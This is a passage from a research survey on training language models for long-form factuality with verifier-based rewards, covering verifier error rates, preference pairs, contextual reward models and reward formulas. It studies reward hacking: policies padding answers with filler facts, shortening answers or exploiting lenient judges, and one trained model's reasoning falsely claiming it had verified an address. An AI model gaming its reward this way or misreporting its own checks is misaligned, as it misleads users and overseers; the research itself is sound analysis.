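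The judges caught most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all of the plain negations. They did worse on good citations, rejecting between 18% and 47% of the supported claims, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar headline F1 scores (0.671 and 0.649), which balance wrong acceptances against wrong rejections, but their error rates were very different. Working back from the published figures, GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of supported claims and accepted about 14% of unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% and accepted about 2%. The evidence supported only 18.4% of the claims in this deliberately hostile report, so the rates may differ on ordinary answers.

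In other tests, some verifiers are too lenient. LLM-AggreFact is a benchmark of 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing gets 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who work for a company that makes one of the best systems, report in *GauntletScore* that these systems reach about 79.5%. Their own system combines three models, two of which, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but rejected only about 67% of unsupported ones. The third was stricter. On the part of the benchmark drawn from *ExpertQA*, all the leading systems scored only about 60%.

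Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore by having two of the researchers independently label 300 claims, using the search results but without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The researchers labelled a claim unsupported if the evidence left it undecided, so the wrongly rejected claims had support in the search results. The untrained model in this study made an average of 27.6 claims per biography, of which VeriScore rejected 15.6. If the audit's rates held throughout, five or six of those rejected claims would have had support. This estimate is rough because the audit sampled accepted and rejected claims equally and the two researchers agreed on only 78% of claims.

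*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a much worse picture than the 97% figure. It ran the older systems on human-labelled answers and found that FActScore accepted 47% of unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%. The audit's numbers imply only about 7% for VeriScore. The two studies used different claims and annotators, and the audit's figure leaves out claims on which its annotators disagreed, which were probably the harder ones. How often VeriScore accepts unsupported claims is therefore much less certain than its tendency to reject good ones.

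Verifiers reach wrong verdicts when they lack the necessary evidence or misjudge the evidence they have. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims from peer reviews against the papers under review, classified 150 errors by hand. In 55% of them, the verifier had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage did not repeat one fine detail, such as an exact count. In another 36%, the search had missed the passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 56 of 62 errors occurred even though the verifier had all the necessary evidence. When the evidence was harder to find, most errors occurred because the collection did not contain it or the search did not find it.

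Verifiers also invent evidence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examined cases where a model failed to detect that a citation pointed to the wrong page. In roughly two-thirds of them, the model's output claimed that the page "expressly states" words that were not there. Instructions to use only the text of the page helped, but raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 25 percentage points.

### A different source, a different score

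Even a perfect verifier would give different scores with different evidence. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice with the same verifier, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model, the average number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5, and precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Switching the evidence also changed which model scored highest, and it affected scores more than any of the training methods did.

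Some of this drop may come from the search. The Wikipedia check retrieved 25-word passages, which can easily split a fact between two passages. But limiting the check to a person's own article also misses facts recorded in other articles. Min and colleagues give the example of Zamfir Arbore, who PerplexityAI said was on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on *Românul* confirms this, but its article on Arbore does not mention it, and an annotator marked the claim as unsupported.

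### What verifier errors do to a reward

Some verification errors that do little harm in an evaluation would damage a reward. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better at verifying individual facts, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, which inflated the overall score. A weaker verifier often came closer to the score from human judgments because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. That is good enough for ranking models, but training compares individual answers, where errors have much less room to cancel.

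Suppose the policy gets one point for each accepted claim, and the verifier wrongly rejects a supported claim with probability $a$ and wrongly accepts an unsupported one with probability $b$. On average, a supported claim gets $1 - a$ points and an unsupported one gets $b$. The policy learns from the difference, which shrinks from 1 with a perfect verifier to $1 - a - b$. With the error rates above, the difference is about 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the errors were random, they would mainly slow learning.

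A verifier's errors are not random, and a policy can learn which claims the verifier tends to accept. When the reward is factual precision, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of acceptance is higher than the answer's current precision. Marrack's biography has four supported claims out of six, a precision of 0.67. Adding a true but obscure claim with a 30% chance of acceptance would lower the expected precision to 0.61, so training would discourage it, while adding a plausible invented claim with an 80% chance would raise the expected precision to 0.69.

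Models are most likely to wrongly reject claims about obscure or recent facts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested 12 language models on whether cited papers exist, and eight of them flagged too many real papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because the papers were unfamiliar. Giving a model databases to search did not solve the problem, because the model flagged a paper as soon as one database had no match. If 2% of citations are fake, only about one in six flags from even the best independent verifier would be correct, so a reward based on such flags would mostly penalize real citations.

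A policy can exploit a verifier's wrong acceptances. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in reinforcement learning, reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could raise Llama-3-70B's average rate of wrong acceptance to 80.6%. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. Nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Leung and colleagues expect a lenient judge to encourage bad citations and a strict one to teach the policy to hedge or cite less, but they didn't train a policy to test this.

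### Cost and speed

Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each. Those sums are manageable for an evaluation, but online training requires checking every answer the policy writes. At Song and colleagues' price, checking four answers to each of 4,000 questions would cost about $41,500.

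Time is an equally serious limit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days. A faster version in the paper sends all the sentences, searches and verdicts for an answer in parallel to a pool of Llama models. This cuts the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours for 16,000 answers.

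Other designs do less work per answer. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and judges all the claims in one pass. EAVer groups related claims so they can share evidence, and its strongest version needs about 3 searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. A cheaper judge may also be as good as an expensive one. Leung and colleagues could not statistically separate any of the eight models they tested on whether a source supports a claim, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest. Developers can also avoid most of the expense by checking a fixed set of answers once, before training starts, and turning the verdicts into preference pairs.

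## Training on comparisons that rank answers by their evidence

In the first systems to train on preference pairs ranked by evidence, people compared the answers with their sources and picked the better answer in each pair. Most later systems use a verifier to do this.

### Raters with the sources in front of them

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser, copy out passages, and then write an answer that cited them. Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its own passages, and chose the better one based on relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. The passages saved raters a lot of research. Deciding whether a set of sources supports a claim is much easier than deciding whether the claim is true, and raters agree on it more often.

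The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons and used it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write answers that the reward model scored higher. In best-of-n sampling, the policy wrote up to 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one, with no further training. Raters preferred the pick from 64 answers to a single answer from the starting model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answer only 58% of the time, perhaps because reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's mistakes more easily.

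Nakano and colleagues suspected that WebGPT made up less information than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot. They also warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick quotes that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that thought can make a wish come true, relying on an unreliable source.

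GopherCite's raters had less to read, because each answer was a claim with one verbatim quotation beneath it. For each of two answers, raters marked whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and then they chose between the two. Menick and colleagues told raters to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced or knew the answer to be false. The reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it was given the quotation without the rest of the page, so it could judge whether the quotation fitted the claim but not whether the next paragraph withdrew the claim.

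| Answers that raters found plausible and supported | Factual questions | Requests for explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| One answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Reward model's pick, before reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reward model's pick, after reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The reward model picked from 64 answers, except in the last cell, where it picked from 16. Each column is based on only about 120 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The system also used the reward model's score to decide when to abstain. When it attempted only the 70% of questions where its answers scored highest, more than 90% of its answers to factual questions and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. On requests for explanation, however, raters found fewer of the reward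 model's picks plausible as it chose among more answers from the reinforcement-learning policy.

Menick and colleagues stated that a supporting quotation does not make an answer true. For example, Red Bull's slogan supports the claim that the drink gives you wings. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true when they marked them as supported. On TruthfulQA, 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were true, compared with 31.0% for the model it was built from, though the older model also gave more non-answers, which that test counts as truthful. Raters who read a quotation from a study also can't tell from it whether later studies failed to replicate the findings.

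### Pairs ranked by automatic fact checks

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced the raters with FActScore. They had a small Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. They then paired the biographies of the same person, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and trained with DPO. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 2,960 scored biographies yield up to 13,320 pairs. A second version used no documents. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and scored the claim by how many of them agreed.

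When claims were checked against Wikipedia, the trained models wrote far fewer unsupported claims about new people and slightly more supported ones. Because FActScore was both the reward and the test, the researchers also hired people to check answers from the older of their two Llama models. On biographies, accuracy rose by 26 points in the human checks and 25 under FActScore. On medical questions, it rose by 18 points in the human checks and 27 under FActScore, a gap that could be due to chance or mild reward hacking. The biographies also became less conversational, and some gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

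Training a model to prefer answers written with retrieved passages can make it less accurate when it writes from memory. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had Llama-2-7B write biographies using retrieved passages, which made them more accurate, and paired these as winners against biographies the model had written from memory. After DPO on these pairs, the model made 34.9 unsupported claims per biography when writing from memory, up from 23.7, and its precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. When both biographies in each pair came from memory and FActScore determined the winner, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

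This probably happened because the retrieved winners contained facts the model didn't know. It could learn to write that kind of detail from a few hundred biographies, but it couldn't learn thousands of new facts from them. Evidence for a training answer therefore helps only if the policy has or remembers that evidence when it writes its own answers.

Lin and colleagues then trained the much larger Llama-2-70B on two sets of answer pairs. In one, the model itself judged which answer followed the instruction better. In the other, a verifier chose the answer with the higher factual precision, but only when the question called for facts and the two answers were about equally helpful. The table gives the average number of claims per biography in this study and in the one by Tian and colleagues. The studies covered different people and used different verifiers, so only comparisons within each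 study are fair.

| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2-7B: fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Then pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Then pairs ranked by the model's consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-70B: fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Then helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Then factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 |
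| Then both kinds of pairs | 23.7 | 30.3 |

The helpfulness pairs added 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones. This is more direct evidence than most that ordinary preference training encourages unsupported detail, although the judge was a language model. Factuality pairs reversed only part of the increase in unsupported claims, even in the full FLAME method, which also changes the fine-tuning data so that the model learns factual answers from its own writing. With that method, the model made 19.5 unsupported claims per biography before preference training and 28.5 after it.

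### Why the better-supported answer is usually shorter

Suppose a model starts a biography of Edith Marrack with the claims most likely to be supported by evidence. The chance of support is 90% for each of the first four claims, 60% for each of the next four, and 30% for each of the four after that. The biography's expected precision is 0.90 if it stops after four claims, 0.75 after eight, and 0.60 after twelve. A judge who ranks by precision will usually choose the shortest biography, even though the model's knowledge of Marrack is the same in all three cases.

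DPO then makes winning answers more likely through whatever change is easiest to learn. A model may need a great many examples to learn which of its claims about obscure people are right, but it needs very few to learn to stop early. Both changes raise its precision, so we can't tell from precision alone which it has learned.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) has a control that separates them, though it fine-tuned models directly on filtered text instead of pairs. The researchers had each model write ten descriptions of each subject, split them into claims, deleted the claims that a verifier rejected, and joined the rest into training text. For Mistral-7B, the share of supported claims in new biographies rose from 29.6% to 69.5%, but the average biography shrank from 63 claims to 11, and the model began to decline more than a quarter of requests. Multiplying these averages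 gives a rough estimate that unsupported claims fell from 44 per biography to 3, and supported ones from 19 to 8.

For the control, the researchers kept the same number of claims but chose them at random. Precision still rose to 53.4%, so about 60% of the improvement came without checking any claims. Across the three models and three subjects tested, this share ranged from about 25% to 70%. Some of the control's improvement may come from refusals, which also increased. Filtering by evidence beat the random filter in all nine cases, and filtering by a classifier trained on the model's internal states usually did better still. Detail dropped partly because the researchers capped the number of claims in the training texts to make the comparison fair.

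Matching the answers in each pair for length keeps the reward model from simply learning to prefer the shorter one. If both biographies in a pair make eight claims, the model can't pick the winner by its length and has to learn something about the claims themselves. The match doesn't have to be exact in every pair, as long as the shorter answer wins about half the time. But sometimes the shorter answer is better because it leaves out a guess, and strict matching discards the pairs that would train the model to recognize this.

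Supported answers are sometimes longer. Training on FLAME's factuality pairs shortened biographies by about 5%, but it lengthened answers on two other sets of factual questions by more than 20% while cutting unsupported claims by over a third. Lin and colleagues did not match the paired answers for length, but they discarded pairs in which one answer was much more helpful, which probably removed many cases where a minimal answer was ranked above a full one.

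Another remedy is to require a minimum amount of information before an answer can be labelled "good". In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) judge answers by F1@100 instead of precision, and train with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, not pairs of answers. They label an answer "good" if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 claims to pass that threshold, which rules out safe answers of only a sentence or two.

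Huang and Chen also label each sentence as good only if the verifier finds support for every claim in it. These labels show the model which part of a long answer was wrong. They repeat the process for three rounds, using new answers from the latest model each time, and report that their models gave more information without losing precision. Amatya and colleagues later found a modest gain when they retested a released FactAlign model, but they couldn't test FLAME because they had no code for it.

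### Reward models that read the retrieved passages

These methods all use a verifier only to produce labels. A contextual reward model instead reads the retrieved passages along with each answer and directly scores the answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built training pairs for such a model from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a reference answer and a passage supporting that answer.

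For each question, the researchers assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three had ten distractors and nothing from the same topic, so the right response was to abstain. The researchers chose distractors at random, by keyword search, or by similarity of meaning. Four openly available models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, answered every question with every set, producing 2,400 answers. The models abstained 95% of the time when all the passages were random, but only about 74% when the distractors looked relevant.

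A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers, and an ordered rule compared every two answers to the same question and passages. When the supporting passage was present, the first difference on this list decided the winner:

1. An attempted answer beats an abstention.
2. An answer that the passages fully support beats one that they don't.
3. An answer with the correct legal conclusion beats one without it.
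4. A complete answer beats one that omits an essential condition or exception.

When the supporting passage was missing, an answer that abstained ranked above any answer that attempted the question, and no other criterion affected the ranking. Ties produced no pair, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

| What decided the pair | Pairs | Winner's average length | Loser's average length |
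|---|---|---|---|
| Passage present, answer beats abstention | 610 | 94 tokens | 11 tokens |
| Passage missing, abstention beats answer | 347 | 12 tokens | 104 tokens |
| Passage present, both answered | 263 | 77 tokens | 78 tokens |

Of the 1,220 pairs, 957 are about whether to answer at all, and only 169 are decided by whether the passages support what the answer says. Correctness decided another 56 and completeness 38. Support was also the hardest thing to label. When three other language models repeated the labelling, all four models agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was an abstention, but much less well on whether the passages supported it. Still, the preferred answer changed in only 1.2% of pairs.

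Because the rule ranks answers first by whether they attempt the question, an answer with an invented legal rule beats an honest "the context is insufficient" whenever the supporting passage was somewhere in the set. This can't have happened often, since the judge labelled about 86% of attempted answers fully supported, but it rewards the fabrication that the pairs are meant to discourage. The rule also gives no credit for caution short of abstention. If the passage is missing, "the context is limited, but the answer is likely no" counts as an attempt, so it loses to an abstention and ties with a confident invention.

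Reward models need some training of this kind. Franzone and colleagues tested existing models on ContextualJudgeBench, a general set of 2,000 pairs that Xu and colleagues published in 2025. Each pair comes with the passages to judge it by. General-purpose models ranked between 54% and 62% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. When the passages didn't contain the answer, these models ranked the abstention higher only 20% to 36% of the time. Skywork-Reward, a model built to score answers, did so 2% of the time. Training a policy against that score would rarely reward it for abstaining.

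The researchers then trained several models with DPO on a mixture of general and legal pairs. The best, Ministral-8B, rose from 56.8% to 72.7% on ContextualJudgeBench. It mostly learned when to abstain. When the passages didn't contain the answer, it preferred the abstention 78% of the time, up from 30%. Its accuracy at spotting unsupported claims rose from 74% to 80% in question answering, a difference of about three pairs, and did not change in summaries.

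### The length imbalance and the 25.6-point gain

On the legal pairs, training at first improved Ministral-8B only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Franzone and colleagues attributed this to length, because an abstention in their data was about a ninth as long as an answer. They scored responses by the probability the model assigned to them. Summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the total. For the legal pairs they used the average per token, which removes that effect from the score but leaves the imbalance in the training data.

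To fix this, they had a copy of Ministral-8B rewrite the short side of each lopsided pair as two or three sentences. Training on the rewritten pairs brought accuracy to 81.8%, and adding the general pairs raised it to 84.9%, 25.6 points above the untrained model. The much smaller Gemma 2-2B gained 19.6 points, so the improvement was not limited to the model that did the rewriting.

The appendices give several reasons to discount this figure. The same copy of Ministral-8B also rewrote test pairs, using the same prompts, and it changed more than their length. When the losing answer was a needless abstention, the prompt told Ministral-8B to replace it with a confident answer from memory and not to refuse. As a result, nearly every abstention left in the legal pairs is the preferred answer. A model could rank most of these pairs correctly without reading the passages, by choosing the abstention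 if there is one and otherwise rejecting whatever sounds like Ministral-8B answering from memory.

Results on other pairs fit this suspicion. On ContextualJudgeBench, which kept its original answers, Ministral-8B scored 73.7% after training on the general pairs and the original legal pairs, and 72.7% when the legal pairs were rewritten, so balancing the lengths did not help there. The gain on the legal pairs was also very uneven, at 35 points on the 156 test pairs but only about 14 on the 124 development pairs, a figure calculated from the combined results. The development pairs may not have been rewritten, since the paper's list of computing costs includes rewriting only for the training and test pairs. All 280 pairs come from about 20 questions, so the published intervals understate the uncertainty.

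There is only limited evidence that the gains transfer to American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" to almost every question. Afterwards, it got 74% of the "no" questions right, but its accuracy on the "yes" questions fell from 100% to 61%. It did get better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points on the same questions. On 117 bar exam questions, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points, or five more correct answers.

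### From ranking pairs to training a policy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of a fixed set of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A policy in training isn't limited to that set and moves towards whatever scores highest, so the kind of mistake a reward model makes matters more than the number of mistakes. Franzone and colleagues read 40 of their best model's mistakes on ContextualJudgeBench. In 55% of them, the model preferred a shorter answer that left out necessary conditions. In another 28%, it preferred a long, unsupported answer, often one that was fluent and closely followed the structure of the passages. A policy could exploit the first kind of mistake by stating conclusions without their conditions, and the second by presenting made-up claims in the same structure as the source.

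WebGPT and GopherCite used their reward models to train policies. GopherCite's share of plausible and supported answers rose by about 10 points, but neither study counted invented claims before and after training. The DPO studies counted unsupported claims and found fewer with factuality pairs than without them, but they trained the policy directly on the pairs, so there was no separate reward model for it to exploit.

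Franzone and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a policy, and they did not test the answers those models write. They describe RAGferee, a 2025 project by Coman and colleagues, as showing that contextual reward models outperform general-purpose judges on answers based on retrieved passages. That result also concerns judging answers rather than writing them. A model trained with DPO can write answers as well as score them, so a first test would be easy to run. One could give the trained Ministral-8B new questions with and without the supporting passage, then count how often it needlessly abstains when it has the passage and how often it invents something when it doesn't.

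## Rewards that count supported claims

A verifier's counts can also serve directly as a reward, using a formula that turns the counts for each new answer into a score. This reward can reflect how much better one answer is than another, while a preference pair records only which one was preferred. Because it scores new answers, it can respond to habits the policy picks up during training, which a fixed set of pairs can't do. Small changes to the formula can change what the policy learns.

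### The three-part reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, applied this idea to long answers. VeriScore extracts an answer's claims and compares them with Google results. If it finds support for $F$ of the $T$ claims, the answer $y$ gets

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}].$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also makes very short answers score badly. When every claim is supported, an answer with one claim gets 0.50, one with ten gets 0.91 and one with fifty gets 0.98.

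The second term rewards detail. Because it is a logarithm, each doubling of the number of supported claims adds about the same amount, roughly 0.07 when $\lambda = 0.1$. The third term adds a bonus of $\mu$ if the answer beats a reference answer. The model that training started from writes the reference answer and judges which of the two is better. Any output that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets a reward of −1 instead. VeriScore checks only the answer, so the content of the reasoning doesn't affect its score.

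An abstention contains no claims, so it gets zero from the first two terms, the same as an answer whose claims are all unsupported. If the policy has learned nothing about Edith Marrack, a guess with a 5% chance of being supported therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", unless the abstention gets the bonus.

### When one more claim pays

Suppose an answer has 8 supported claims out of 10, and the policy could add another with probability $p$ of being supported. The first term would change from 8/11 to an expected $(8+p)/12$, which is an improvement only if

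$$p > \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73.$$

In general the break-even probability is $F/(T+1)$, which is close to the answer's current precision. The detail term lowers it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a supported claim also earns $0.1\log(10/9)$, or about 0.011, and the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{8/11 - 8/12}{1/12 + 0.1\log(10/9)} \approx 0.65.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the break-even is 0.72, only slightly lower than with no detail term. For long answers with precision $P$, it approaches $P^2/(P+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.71 for an answer with a precision of 0.8 but 0.42 for one with a precision of 0.5, so more doubtful claims are worth adding to an answer that is already less precise.

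Filler claims pass all of these thresholds. A well-known fact is almost certain to have support, and neither of the first two terms depends on whether it addresses the question. In an early experiment, the Meta researchers' model learned to add such facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

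Here is how the first two terms would score three possible answers to that question, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and made-up counts:

| Answer | Supported / total | Precision term | Detail term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim about Wildes, then stops | 1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Ten claims about Wildes | 6 / 10 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| One about Wildes, 19 about immigration law | 20 / 20 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.26 |

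The researchers set the bonus for beating the reference at 0.1, which would raise the second answer's score only to 0.84. Even without the detail term, the third answer would win 0.95 to 0.65. The bonus can change the order of answers only when their scores are already close.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, identifies the same weakness in penalties based on the share of false claims. A model can lower that share by adding true statements of little value, without fixing its important errors. Baichuan-M3's reward therefore gives claims different weights.

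### Training and results

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger Llama model wrote 7,000 training questions, imitating both real chatbot users and an existing set of factual questions. For each of 3,000 questions, the policy wrote ten answers with reasoning, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 for GRPO, with four answers per question. The verifier needed 32 GPUs, as many as the training.

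For the final test, the researchers used the original VeriScore, which runs on different language models from the version used in training. They also had GPT-4o compare each answer with the untrained model's. A win rate above 50% means that GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers more often.

| Benchmark | Precision, before and after | Supported claims, before and after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
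| LongFact (objects and concepts) | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA (information requests) | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact (users' factual requests) | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| FACTORY (hard questions) | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench (hard chatbot prompts) | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Reported average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |

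The hallucination rate, meaning the share of claims without support, fell by 23.1 points on average, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. (The six starting figures for supported claims average 24.1, which would make the rise 20%.) Precision improved a lot on every benchmark, but the number of supported claims barely rose on LongFact and FAVA. About two fifths of the increase came from FACTORY, the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the untrained model. A small model is unlikely to have known more than twice as many relevant facts about hard subjects as it stated before training, so some of the extra claims on FACTORY are probably filler.

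The paper includes two answers about New York's Bellevue Hospital. The untrained model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists and gave a figure of over 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model described the emergency department only as one of the busiest in the city, a case of backoff. Its answer also contained a lot of padding about the evolution of psychiatric care. Its reasoning included a claim that it had verified the hospital's address before, although it could not look anything up.

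The researchers also trained a version with DPO, on pairs of similar length ranked by precision. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Online training doesn't account for the whole gap, because the DPO pairs weren't ranked by relevance. When GRPO was also rewarded for precision alone, its win rate was 43.5%.

No human checked any of these answers. Using different models for training and testing guards against the quirks of one model, but not against weaknesses in the VeriScore procedure. For example, a filler claim counts as a success in both training and testing.

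### What each term contributed

The most informative results come from switching the terms on and off. These are averages over the same six benchmarks:

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
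| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

When the reward measured only precision, the policy cut its unsupported claims by more than half and added supported ones, but GPT-4o judged its answers worse than before. The researchers found that some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a small reward term for detail raised precision and detail further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. A closer look showed that general statements were inflating both measures.

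The detail term is very unlikely to have caused this directly. Adding eight supported claims to the average answer from the precision-only run would raise the precision term by about 0.044 and the detail term, at $\lambda = 0.01$, by about 0.002. Nearly all the reward for filler came from precision, and chance may have affected how early filler appeared in each run.

Adding the relevance bonus to the precision reward raised the win rate by almost 11 points, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. The resulting model produced the headline results, so the 23% increase in detail came from a reward with its detail term switched off. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy made 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but it also made six more unsupported ones than the headline model, and its win rate fell below 50% again. The bonus is also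 a crude guard, because once an answer beats the untrained model's, making it more relevant earns no further reward.

### Why answers shrink under stricter formulas

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, had the opposite problem. Their reward for long answers was

$$R = C - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}},$$

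where $C$ is 1 only if a verifier finds support for every claim, and 0 otherwise. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some, and 0 for a rich one.

Suppose an answer passes only if all its claims are supported, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.60. With five claims, the expected reward is 0.77 minus a 0.10 penalty for brevity, or 0.67. With two claims, it is 0.90 minus a 0.20 penalty, or 0.70. The shortest answer has the highest expected reward, even though the penalty is intended to prevent this.

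The trained models wrote less. When Qwen3-4B answered questions about a supplied document, its claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2 and the share with support rose from 83.6% to 93.1%, which implies that supported claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9. On LongFact, supported claims fell from about 20 to 14. In biographies, the total number of claims halved, but supported ones rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 and unsupported ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9, even though the model now declined about 30% of these requests. Shorter answers can therefore contain more supported claims if most of what the model used to write was unsupported.

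Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies for shrinking answers. One gave a point when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims barely rose, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The other remedy scored each answer by dividing its number of claims by the number in the original model's answer. This made answers longer, but accuracy was lower than with the other two schemes on every long-answer test. The density penalty kept accuracy higher but left answers short. Wang and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims, which slightly improved the accuracy of individual claims and changed little else.

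### Changing the evidence or the target of the credit

Wang and colleagues varied how a reward counts claims. Other researchers changed what a claim must agree with, or which words the score affects. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares answers with facts that the model already produces. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each sentence is necessary as well as correct. Two other methods check the reasoning that precedes an answer. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) scores this reasoning sentence by sentence, and *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each fact within a sentence.

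| Method | What the verifier compares claims with | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Web search results | Whole output |
| Li and colleagues (KLCF) | Checklist of the model's own verified facts, plus a reward model's memory | Whole output |
| Ryu and colleagues (FORK) | Rubric for the question, plus a grader's own knowledge | Whole output |
| Li and Ng (FSPO) | Wikipedia passages supplied with the question | Each reasoning sentence |
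| Xie and colleagues (FARCA) | Wikipedia passages supplied with the question | The words that state each fact |

### Rewarding facts the model already knows

Training a model to state facts it doesn't know can encourage it to make things up. Li and colleagues avoid this by first finding out what the model can say correctly. Before training, the model writes eight answers to each training question. A second model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about eleven facts.

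During training, a small model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer ($c$ items), contradicted by it ($d$) or missing from it ($m$). Two scores follow:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{c}{c+d+m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

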